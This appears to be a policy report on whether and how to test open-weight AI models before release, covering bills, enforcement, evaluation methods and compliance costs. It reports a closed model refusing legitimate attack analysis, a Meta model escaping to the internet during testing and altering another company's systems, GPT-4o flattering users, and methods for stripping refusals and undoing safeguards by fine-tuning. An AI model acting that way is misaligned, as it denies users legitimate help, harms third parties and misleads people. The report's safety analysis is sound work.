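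His main example was biology. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

Amodei slightly overstated the signatories' claim. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that open models broaden defensive capability, not that defenders always gain more. Both sides could be right about different dangers. A software company that finds a flaw with an open model can often fix it within days, but there is no equally fast remedy for a new virus. A mandate could therefore set a higher capability threshold for blocking a release in cybersecurity than in biology.

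Amodei wanted "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly hospitals install software updates. After seeing the results, someone will still have to judge which side gains more.

The letter's claim about defenders gained some support from Hugging Face's experience in July, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then got valuable help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

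This shows closed models' guardrails failing a legitimate user when it mattered, but it is poor evidence for exempting open models from tests. A test would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face only if the model had failed it. Because GLM-5.2 would analyse attacks, it could also have helped the attacker.

Several other arguments in the Brookings article concern models that a frontier mandate would not cover. For example, running a model inside a car or a search-and-rescue drone avoids the delay of contacting a data centre, but models that fit in a drone are far below any proposed threshold. The article also warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give other countries the lead in open models. This warning is more relevant, though how far it applies to a testing mandate depends on what the tests cost and how many models fail them.

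### The case for testing both kinds

Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Whether open models pose more risk would then "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". People who don't sell closed models have made the same argument.

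Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that banning open models is "a terrible idea" but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from safety requirements. He uses two of Meta's models to show what is wrong with the exemption. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 could skip a review that applied to 1.1, even though Meta couldn't withdraw 1.2 after release if it had the same fault.

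The decision to publish a model's weights comes after training and doesn't change what the model can do, so it is a strange reason not to test the model's capabilities. Exempting open-weight models could also reward a developer for publishing a model it was unsure about, because the developer could avoid the review by announcing an open release.

The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because criminals use it without the safeguards that were on when the developer tested it. MacCarthy gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus for a global pandemic, and got an answer. But MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this possibility is no reason to leave them out.

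That reply has two weaknesses. A closed developer that offers fine-tuning can inspect the job, refuse it and ban the customer, and distillation produces a new model, usually a less capable one. A better reply is that developers can test a model without its safeguards, as a careful developer would have done under SB 1047. The objection works only against tests that rely on the model refusing harmful requests.

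Under equal testing, a closed model might pass because of its developer's monitoring and filters, while an open model with identical dangerous abilities fails. Supporters of equal testing tend to overlook this. Open-source developers can fairly call it a disadvantage, as critics of SB 1047 did. But it results from their choice to release the weights, and a regulator could remove it only by ignoring a real difference in risk.

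### Lighter duties for open models

The third position is to include open-weight developers but require less of them, or something different. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control" and that open projects should not simply be exempt.

Slater takes an example from outside AI safety, a 2025 California law requiring operating system providers to ask users for their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Microsoft or Apple can do this fairly easily, but volunteers who maintain a version of the free operating system Linux may not have user accounts at all. Legislators later excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater also points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely leaves out free software supplied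 outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for certain organisations that look after open-source projects.

These exemptions make sense because the volunteers lacked the means to comply. The same reasoning would excuse an open-weight developer from monitoring strangers' computers, but a company that has spent millions of dollars on a training run would still have to test the model, since it has the staff and hardware to do so. Applied consistently, Slater's principle supports giving open-weight models the same tests as closed models before release and fewer duties afterwards.

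Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts some developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. Qualifying developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

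These exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them whether or not they publish the weights. Below it, the Act doesn't require this evaluation of any general-purpose model. The open-source exemption therefore reduces developers' paperwork without excusing them from a safety test, so it isn't a precedent for the American exclusion. This is sensible because publishing a model makes some documentation redundant but doesn't make a dangerous model less harmful.

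*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by three writers for the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbor that leading American laboratories have requested. The safe harbor would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Laboratories that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

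Open-source developers might find testing easier to accept under this proposal, because it would be part of a bargain that produced more open models, whereas most mandates treat testing as a condition of publication. Start-ups would gain most from the schedule, because they could plan around future American releases instead of relying on whatever Chinese companies publish next.

The proposal gives some laboratories a reason to welcome a failed evaluation, whereas developers usually want to pass. According to the proposal, the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. A laboratory that shares this fear but wants the safe harbor could keep its weights private if its model failed. Evaluators would need to be independent enough to resist pressure from such companies, and from start-ups and politicians who want the next release soon. The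 bargain also wouldn't cover developers that already publish weights and don't need an antitrust exemption, so it could supplement a testing mandate but not replace one.

### Enforcing a failed test once copies exist

If a model fails its tests before the developer publishes its weights, a regulator can use ordinary enforcement. It can threaten a fine or ask a court to block the release, and the developer is an identifiable company with something to lose. Enforcement is difficult when a developer publishes without testing, or when a model passes but turns out to be dangerous.

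The fine for publishing open weights without a required test must be large enough at the outset to deter the company. Regulators often use daily fines, which grow until the offender complies, but an open-weight developer cannot end the violation by withdrawing the model. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, about 7 percent of the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at the earlier example's $2 per chip-hour, so a company might simply pay it.

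Governments can still act against the companies that distribute and run an open-weight model after copies are in circulation. MacCarthy argues that bad actors would have to get an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could cover all of these companies. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and says that many governments have banned guns and made the public safer.

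Illegal images, which he also mentions, are a closer comparison than guns because, like AI models, they can be copied for free. Laws against them deter many people and remove the material from legitimate websites, though copies still circulate. Similar laws for AI models might do a lot to prevent careless use by businesses and casual misuse. They would do much less to stop a group that is planning a biological attack and already expects to break the law. Amodei made a similar point about banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

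Controls on cloud companies also work best on the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100. Few people own that much hardware, and renting it costs about $36 an hour at the same prices. American cloud companies could refuse to run the model, though foreign ones might not. K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, would need about 188 gigabytes at the same compression and fit on three of these chips, which a small company could buy and keep on its own premises. Controls on cloud companies will therefore become less effective as smaller models improve.

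A regulator should still have the power to order hosts to remove a dangerous model, since removal can slow its spread. But it should set the pass mark for an open release on the assumption that a mistaken release can't be undone. When a test result is close to the pass mark, the regulator could let the developer offer the model through its own service for a few weeks before releasing the weights, so that any problem appears while the developer can still respond to it.

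### Reaching foreign developers

A voluntary American framework gives Chinese developers little reason to take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In the same article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House AI adviser, suggested that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies.

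A mandatory test for American developers alone could give foreign developers an advantage. If the Chinese company Moonshot publishes an untested model while an American competitor waits for its test results, some users will choose Moonshot's, and the world will be only slightly safer. This is the best practical argument for exempting open models. The argument is much stronger when the foreign model is as capable as the American one than when the American model would be the first of its kind.

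Regulators can take this into account by basing a mandate on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from models people can already download. But two companies could then take turns releasing slightly more capable models, each arguing that its model added almost nothing to the risk from the last one. SB 53 partly prevents this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model that SB 53 regulates. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by showing that Kimi K3 gives the same ones.

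Governments can also make testing a condition of access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and non-EU developers of systemic-risk models must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that only uploads free weights from abroad has less reason to obey such an order than one that sells services to European customers. MacCarthy wants the United States to set a similar condition for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic.

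When a developer ignores the rule, regulators can act only through companies at home. In 2025, according to Axios, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and publishing an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. No host can honestly guarantee the security of a model it didn't train, so the hosting condition would work much like a ban. A more reasonable rule would let hosts offer any model above the threshold once someone competent has tested it.

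Open-weight models can be tested by someone other than the developer. A government would struggle to examine a foreign closed model without the company's help, but anyone can download and test an open-weight one. American officials have already evaluated DeepSeek's models, and the Manhattan Institute cites independent testing that found Chinese models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. Such testing comes too late to stop publication, but hosts and users can use the results to judge a model's risks. It would also mean that domestic developers are no longer the only ones whose models get tested.

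Preventing a dangerous foreign release altogether requires the foreign government's cooperation. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons because China would benefit too. MacCarthy adds that the United States gave up some leverage by exempting open models, since it can hardly offer China access to its market in exchange for tests it doesn't require.

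### How the pending bills treat open weights

California legislators introduced two bills on December 7, 2026 that would affect open-weight developers without singling them out. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Bauer-Kahan's official summary defines coverage by training and spending and does not mention open weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would probably cover Kimi K3, so AB 1 could become the first American law to require developers to test open-weight models.

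Its heaviest requirements, including state-appointed evaluators inside companies, apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's June proposal. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on research computing alone over a recent year, so they could meet the definition if enough of that spending counts as frontier research. It is unclear whether California could place an evaluator in a Beijing office.

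AB 1 would also let the California Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Such an order would work equally well for open and closed models before release, but once a model's weights are published, its developer could suspend the model only on its own service. Legislators should state this limit in the bill, or they will repeat the argument over SB 1047's shutdown clause. They should also decide whether an emergency order can apply to companies that only host models, since Newsweek's summary describes AB 1 as a law for companies that train them.

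The other bill, SB 27, is meant to slow AI development and is not mainly about testing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill's main limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier research and development. These thresholds exclude most open-weight developers, but a company like Meta could meet them.

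Such a company would have to limit the share of its computing power that it uses for frontier research. For a set period after changing a new model's weights, it also could not use the model to automate that research. It could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues do not list publishing the weights among the permitted uses, and the bill should specify whether publication counts as serving customers. If it does, everyone else could immediately use the model for AI research while its developer could not. Lifland and colleagues already worry that start-ups could do such research with large developers' models and that the results would get back to those developers. Published weights would make this easier. If publication doesn't count, SB 27 would impose a delay on open releases that closed ones would not face.

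Congress could override much of this. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*, it would subject frontier developers to reporting duties, mandatory third-party audits and possible civil penalties. Semafor's outline of the draft also includes incident reporting but no separate rule for open weights. An open-weight developer could meet all of these duties if incident reports are due only once it knows of an incident.

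The draft would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center's standards would be voluntary, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that, as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements. If Congress passed it unchanged, AB 1's duty to test open-weight models before release might never take effect.

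## Testing a model before its weights are published

Testing an open-weight model before release is harder than testing a closed one, whether or not a law requires it. The developer of a closed model can test it as customers will use it, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, and can later fix what the tests missed. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which was later downloaded over 3 million times a month.

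Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer has to assess the most dangerous version someone could realistically make from the weights. The developer first names the severe harms it is worried about, then measures what the model can do without safeguards, estimates what a determined modifier could add, compares the result with models people already have, and decides whether to publish. Casper and colleagues note that there are no standard methods yet for testing modified models. The fullest public example is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

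### Naming the harms

Under its internal rules, OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level. In biology, OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat that they would not otherwise have had. A developer should set such a threshold before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to set it just above its own result.

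Evaluators can't ask a novice to make a pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. For one of OpenAI's tests, biologists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that a model could not find online. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the model had to identify the mistake. In cybersecurity, the usual tasks are puzzles in which the model has to break into a program to find hidden text, and attacks on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges".

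### Measuring ability without the refusals

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows why a developer should test more than the version it plans to release. The test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 percent. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts.

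Government evaluators have only partly dealt with this problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with closed American models, whose developers had turned off their external filters for the capability tests. But CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place and did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without them, so it describes its findings on misuse as a lower bound.

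This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no bad intent. The gap is more serious in biology, where CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer than American models, which doesn't show how much it could help someone make a weapon.

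Even without refusals, a model's score depends on how well the evaluators use it. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI didn't use the instructions recommended by the model's developer. An evaluator who knows a model less well than its developer does can easily underestimate what it can do.

### Estimating what a modifier could add

Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser to help it, and another as capable as possible at hacking.

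They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

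The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles but hardly improved. It scored below o3 and could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on good ideas too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

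According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the model, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Their study is still much better evidence than a list of refused requests.

A safety test's result depends heavily on the attacker the regulator assumes. If that attacker has only a few hundred dollars, almost any model will look safe. OpenAI's upper limit is sensible, because an attacker who could train an equally good model from scratch would not need the published weights. A regulator should state the attacker's assumed budget and skills, so that developers can plan for the test and outsiders can compare results.

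Few developers report similar tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found such a test only in OpenAI's. Some of the other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

### Comparing with models people already have

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to assess how much risk releasing it would add. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave the other models no extra training, so their comparison probably overstated the modified gpt-oss's lead.

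Comparing a new model with those already available to download protects developers from pointless restrictions. If anyone can download a model with certain abilities, stopping a second developer from publishing an equally capable one makes nobody much safer. Non-profits and start-ups would benefit most from the comparison, since their models usually come out after stronger ones.

But the answer depends on which models count as already available. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If closed models count, almost no open release adds risk, because a closed model could already do the same. But attackers can't use closed models as freely as open ones, because the developers monitor use. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse as a stand-in for what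 attackers could get by tricking the real one, which overstates the help available to them. It would be fairer to count a closed model only for the dangerous tasks it can be made to help with.

A new model can also pose more risk than an existing one with the same scores if it runs on much cheaper hardware, because more people can then use the same abilities. At half a byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while Kimi K2, one of the models OpenAI compared it with, needs seven.

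Small steps also add up, because each release raises the baseline for the next, as in the earlier case of two companies taking turns. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 percent on a test where 60 percent would be dangerous, and a regulator allows any release that is no more than 5 points better than existing models. Six developers in a row could each add 5 points and reach 60 percent without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

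Open-weight models have been improving quickly at hacking. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot published in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). The best American models reached step 28.5.

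Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. UK AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model attacked three new, better-defended networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). UK AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same while both have become more capable, so a regulator who looked only at the gap would have missed the increase in capability.

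Small differences between models can also come from the way evaluators run a test. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in the joint assessment. In CAISI's earlier report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the same benchmark. The 2.6-point difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is about a third of Kimi K3's lead. If a rule depends on a difference of a few points, the same evaluator should test both models in the same way.

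### Safeguards that survive further training

If a model does too well on these tests, its developer needs a safeguard that other people can't easily undo. The usual methods, which developers apply to a finished model, are weak. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of steps of further training (a step is one small update to the weights), but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred once other researchers tried to break it. Regulators should not accept a claim that a safeguard is durable if only the developer has tested it.

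Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. For some versions, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, they used a small AI model to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

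The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

The attack still took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at the earlier example's $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The documents and questions they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. But nobody knows how much of such material an attacker would need.

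Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a document containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, stopped the model from using the document, but none of their defences held when the model was both trained further and given documents. An attacker who already has the right documents may not need much help from a model, though a capable model could still explain them and adapt the instructions.

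It is unclear whether filtering will work for the largest models. By the formula used earlier, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly an 800th of the estimate for Kimi K3. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is much milder than removing it. Casper and colleagues say filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking knowledge may be the hardest to filter, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

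Filtering also leaves the developer without a model that can help legitimate virologists. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose storing sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model. The technology company AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on the research, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

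One method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only about half the time. The developer can later delete the module and, ideally, most of the model's virology knowledge with it. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish the weights of the reduced one.

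Roland and colleagues measured how much capability remained by finding how far through training an ordinary model reached the same performance. In an experiment with children's stories, their model scored 99 percent on a topic whose module was still there and 61 percent on a topic whose module they had deleted. Removing all stories on that topic from the training data gave 65 percent. The 61 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because predicting any story mostly takes general English. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering the training data. Their method produced all five versions they wanted from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

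Two further results are encouraging for open releases. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind ordinary models in the deleted fields. The method also worked better than filtering on poorly sorted data. When half of the training data had no labels, it left performance in the deleted fields at 60 percent, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

However, Roland and colleagues tested the reduced models against only about half a million tokens of further training, one six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. They haven't tried the method on a frontier model or checked whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They also expect problems where harmful and useful abilities overlap. The research justifies larger trials, but it is too early for a regulator to accept a deleted module as proof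 of safety.

Developers have to choose either method before they start training. A developer that finds a problem in its final tests can only start again, rely on a weaker safeguard or keep the weights private. Developers would therefore be wise to test smaller or unfinished versions first.

### Publishing, waiting or releasing in stages

A developer or regulator can use these results to compare the most dangerous realistic version of the model with both the danger level and the models already in circulation.

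| Most dangerous realistic version | Compared with models anyone can download | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the danger level | Any result | Publish |
| Near the danger level | No more capable | Publish, perhaps in stages |
| Near the danger level | Clearly more capable | Delay for more tests, then release in stages |
| Above the danger level | Clearly more capable | Withhold the weights |
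| Above the danger level | No more capable | Disputed |

People disagree about whether to publish a model that is dangerous but no more so than one already available. Supporters of the marginal approach would publish it, because withholding it would deprive users of something useful without hindering attackers. Their opponents would reply that the limit then stops mattering as soon as one developer breaks it. The case for publishing is reasonable if the older model is just as cheap and easy to run, but weak if the new one would reach many more people.

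Delaying release is the mildest alternative to publishing a model's weights. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, citing safety concerns, and Özcan and colleagues thought this might set a valuable precedent. They want developers to open models gradually as the evidence of safety improves.

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights by giving it first to a few testers and then offering it through the developer's own service. Casper and colleagues suggest that the service could also let customers fine-tune the model, with deliberately few limits on the training data, so that the developer could see how people might misuse it. None of the ten developers they examined reported releasing a model in stages for safety.

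Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. It may have staggered the releases for commercial reasons. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, which left Moonshot about four days to respond before the planned date. They had examined only hacking, and could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, after the weights were out. A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights is useful only if evaluators can finish in time and someone is prepared to act on the results.

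Monitoring customers can also miss deliberate misuse, however long the trial period lasts, because someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. A trial period is good for finding accidental problems, like GPT-4o's flattery, but it can't replace a test in which skilled people try to make the model dangerous.

Researchers have looked for ways to let people run a model without handing over all of it, for example by keeping some of its layers on the developer's server. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part. Developers can also encrypt the weights so that only they can prepare inputs for them, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any frontier model has.

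### False reassurance and false alarm

A test is falsely reassuring if it finds no dangerous capabilities but someone later elicits them from the same weights. This might happen because people have better tools or more computing power months later, or because the evaluators didn't try often enough. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in ten, evaluators who make ten attempts have a 35 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes thirty attempts has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

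Regulators could find some of these mistakes by repeating the tests six months after release on the most capable modified versions they can find. The weights couldn't be recalled, but the results would show how far off the original estimate was and help evaluators set a safer margin for the next model. The absence of a known disaster is much weaker evidence, and Özcan and colleagues caution against treating it as proof of safety, particularly while models are improving so quickly.

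A high test score is a false alarm if it doesn't reflect a real danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46 percent on a widely used multiple-choice test of biological-threat knowledge just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The simulated network that Kimi K3 took over had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

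False alarms are harder to discover, because nobody can observe whether a model kept private would have caused harm if its weights had been published. The best clue would be that similar models had long been public elsewhere without measurably adding to harm. A regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken release, so it should set a date for retesting any model it blocks.

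## Measuring the burden on small developers and reducing it

Training a model to be as dangerous as possible and then paying experts to examine it takes money and staff that OpenAI has but EleutherAI may not. Opponents of testing mandates say these costs would price out small and non-profit developers and lead larger ones to stop publishing weights. Published estimates contradict the first claim for models above today's thresholds, but not for models ten times smaller. There is little evidence on whether larger developers would stop publishing weights.

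### What compliance costs a covered developer

The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, priced a draft by the European Parliament, not the final AI Act. It assumed a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, for three months if the model took 10^24 FLOP to train and for longer if it took more. It added the cost of outside evaluation, including a second attempt after a failure, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It estimated the total at no more than 1.34 percent of the investment in a model.

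That percentage depends on a high estimate of what a model costs. The Future Society counted the purchase of the chips and, for every size of model, €41 million in wages. It derived the wage figure from OpenAI's staff costs. Wages make up about two-thirds of the total at 10^24 FLOP, and few non-profits have such a payroll. The table therefore adds a harsher comparison, with the cost of renting chips for the final training run. This uses the earlier example's price of $2 per chip-hour and treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

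| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost per model | Share of total investment | Chip rental for the final run | Compliance cost as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €824,000 | 1.34% | $1.4 million | 59% |
| 10^25 | €981,000 | 0.42% | $14 million | 7% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | $139 million | 1% |

The last column overstates the burden, because developers spend far more on research than on the final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent over $140 million on research computing in a year, and €981,000 is less than 1 percent of that. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also puts the cost of a 10^25 run higher, at tens of millions of euros. A developer that reaches the EU's threshold can afford the €981,000.

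A developer training a model with 10^24 FLOP may not be able to afford compliance. For Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, compliance would have cost about half as much as renting the chips to train it. The Future Society was confident that binding rules at 10^24 FLOP would not hinder innovation, but the six companies it counted at that level included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The best-known estimate of the compliance burden of New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $148 an hour, a rate for cybersecurity consultants from his earlier essay *How much might AI legislation cost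 in the U.S.?*, the first year would cost between $158,000 and $416,000. The upper figure is 0.3 percent of the chip rental for a 10^26 run. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and these concerned a draft that still required outside audits. But even the highest of them amounts to about one and a half employees' work for a year, so the RAISE Act is unlikely to price out anyone who can train such a model.

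The same essay discusses the Commerce Department's estimate for a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called this far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the cost could reach $815,500 per company, which is still about 0.6 percent of the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 run. But these estimates are for compiling reports, which is cheaper than running new tests.

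California's SB 53 requires little of smaller developers above its compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they must report their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A good model card already contains nearly all of this.

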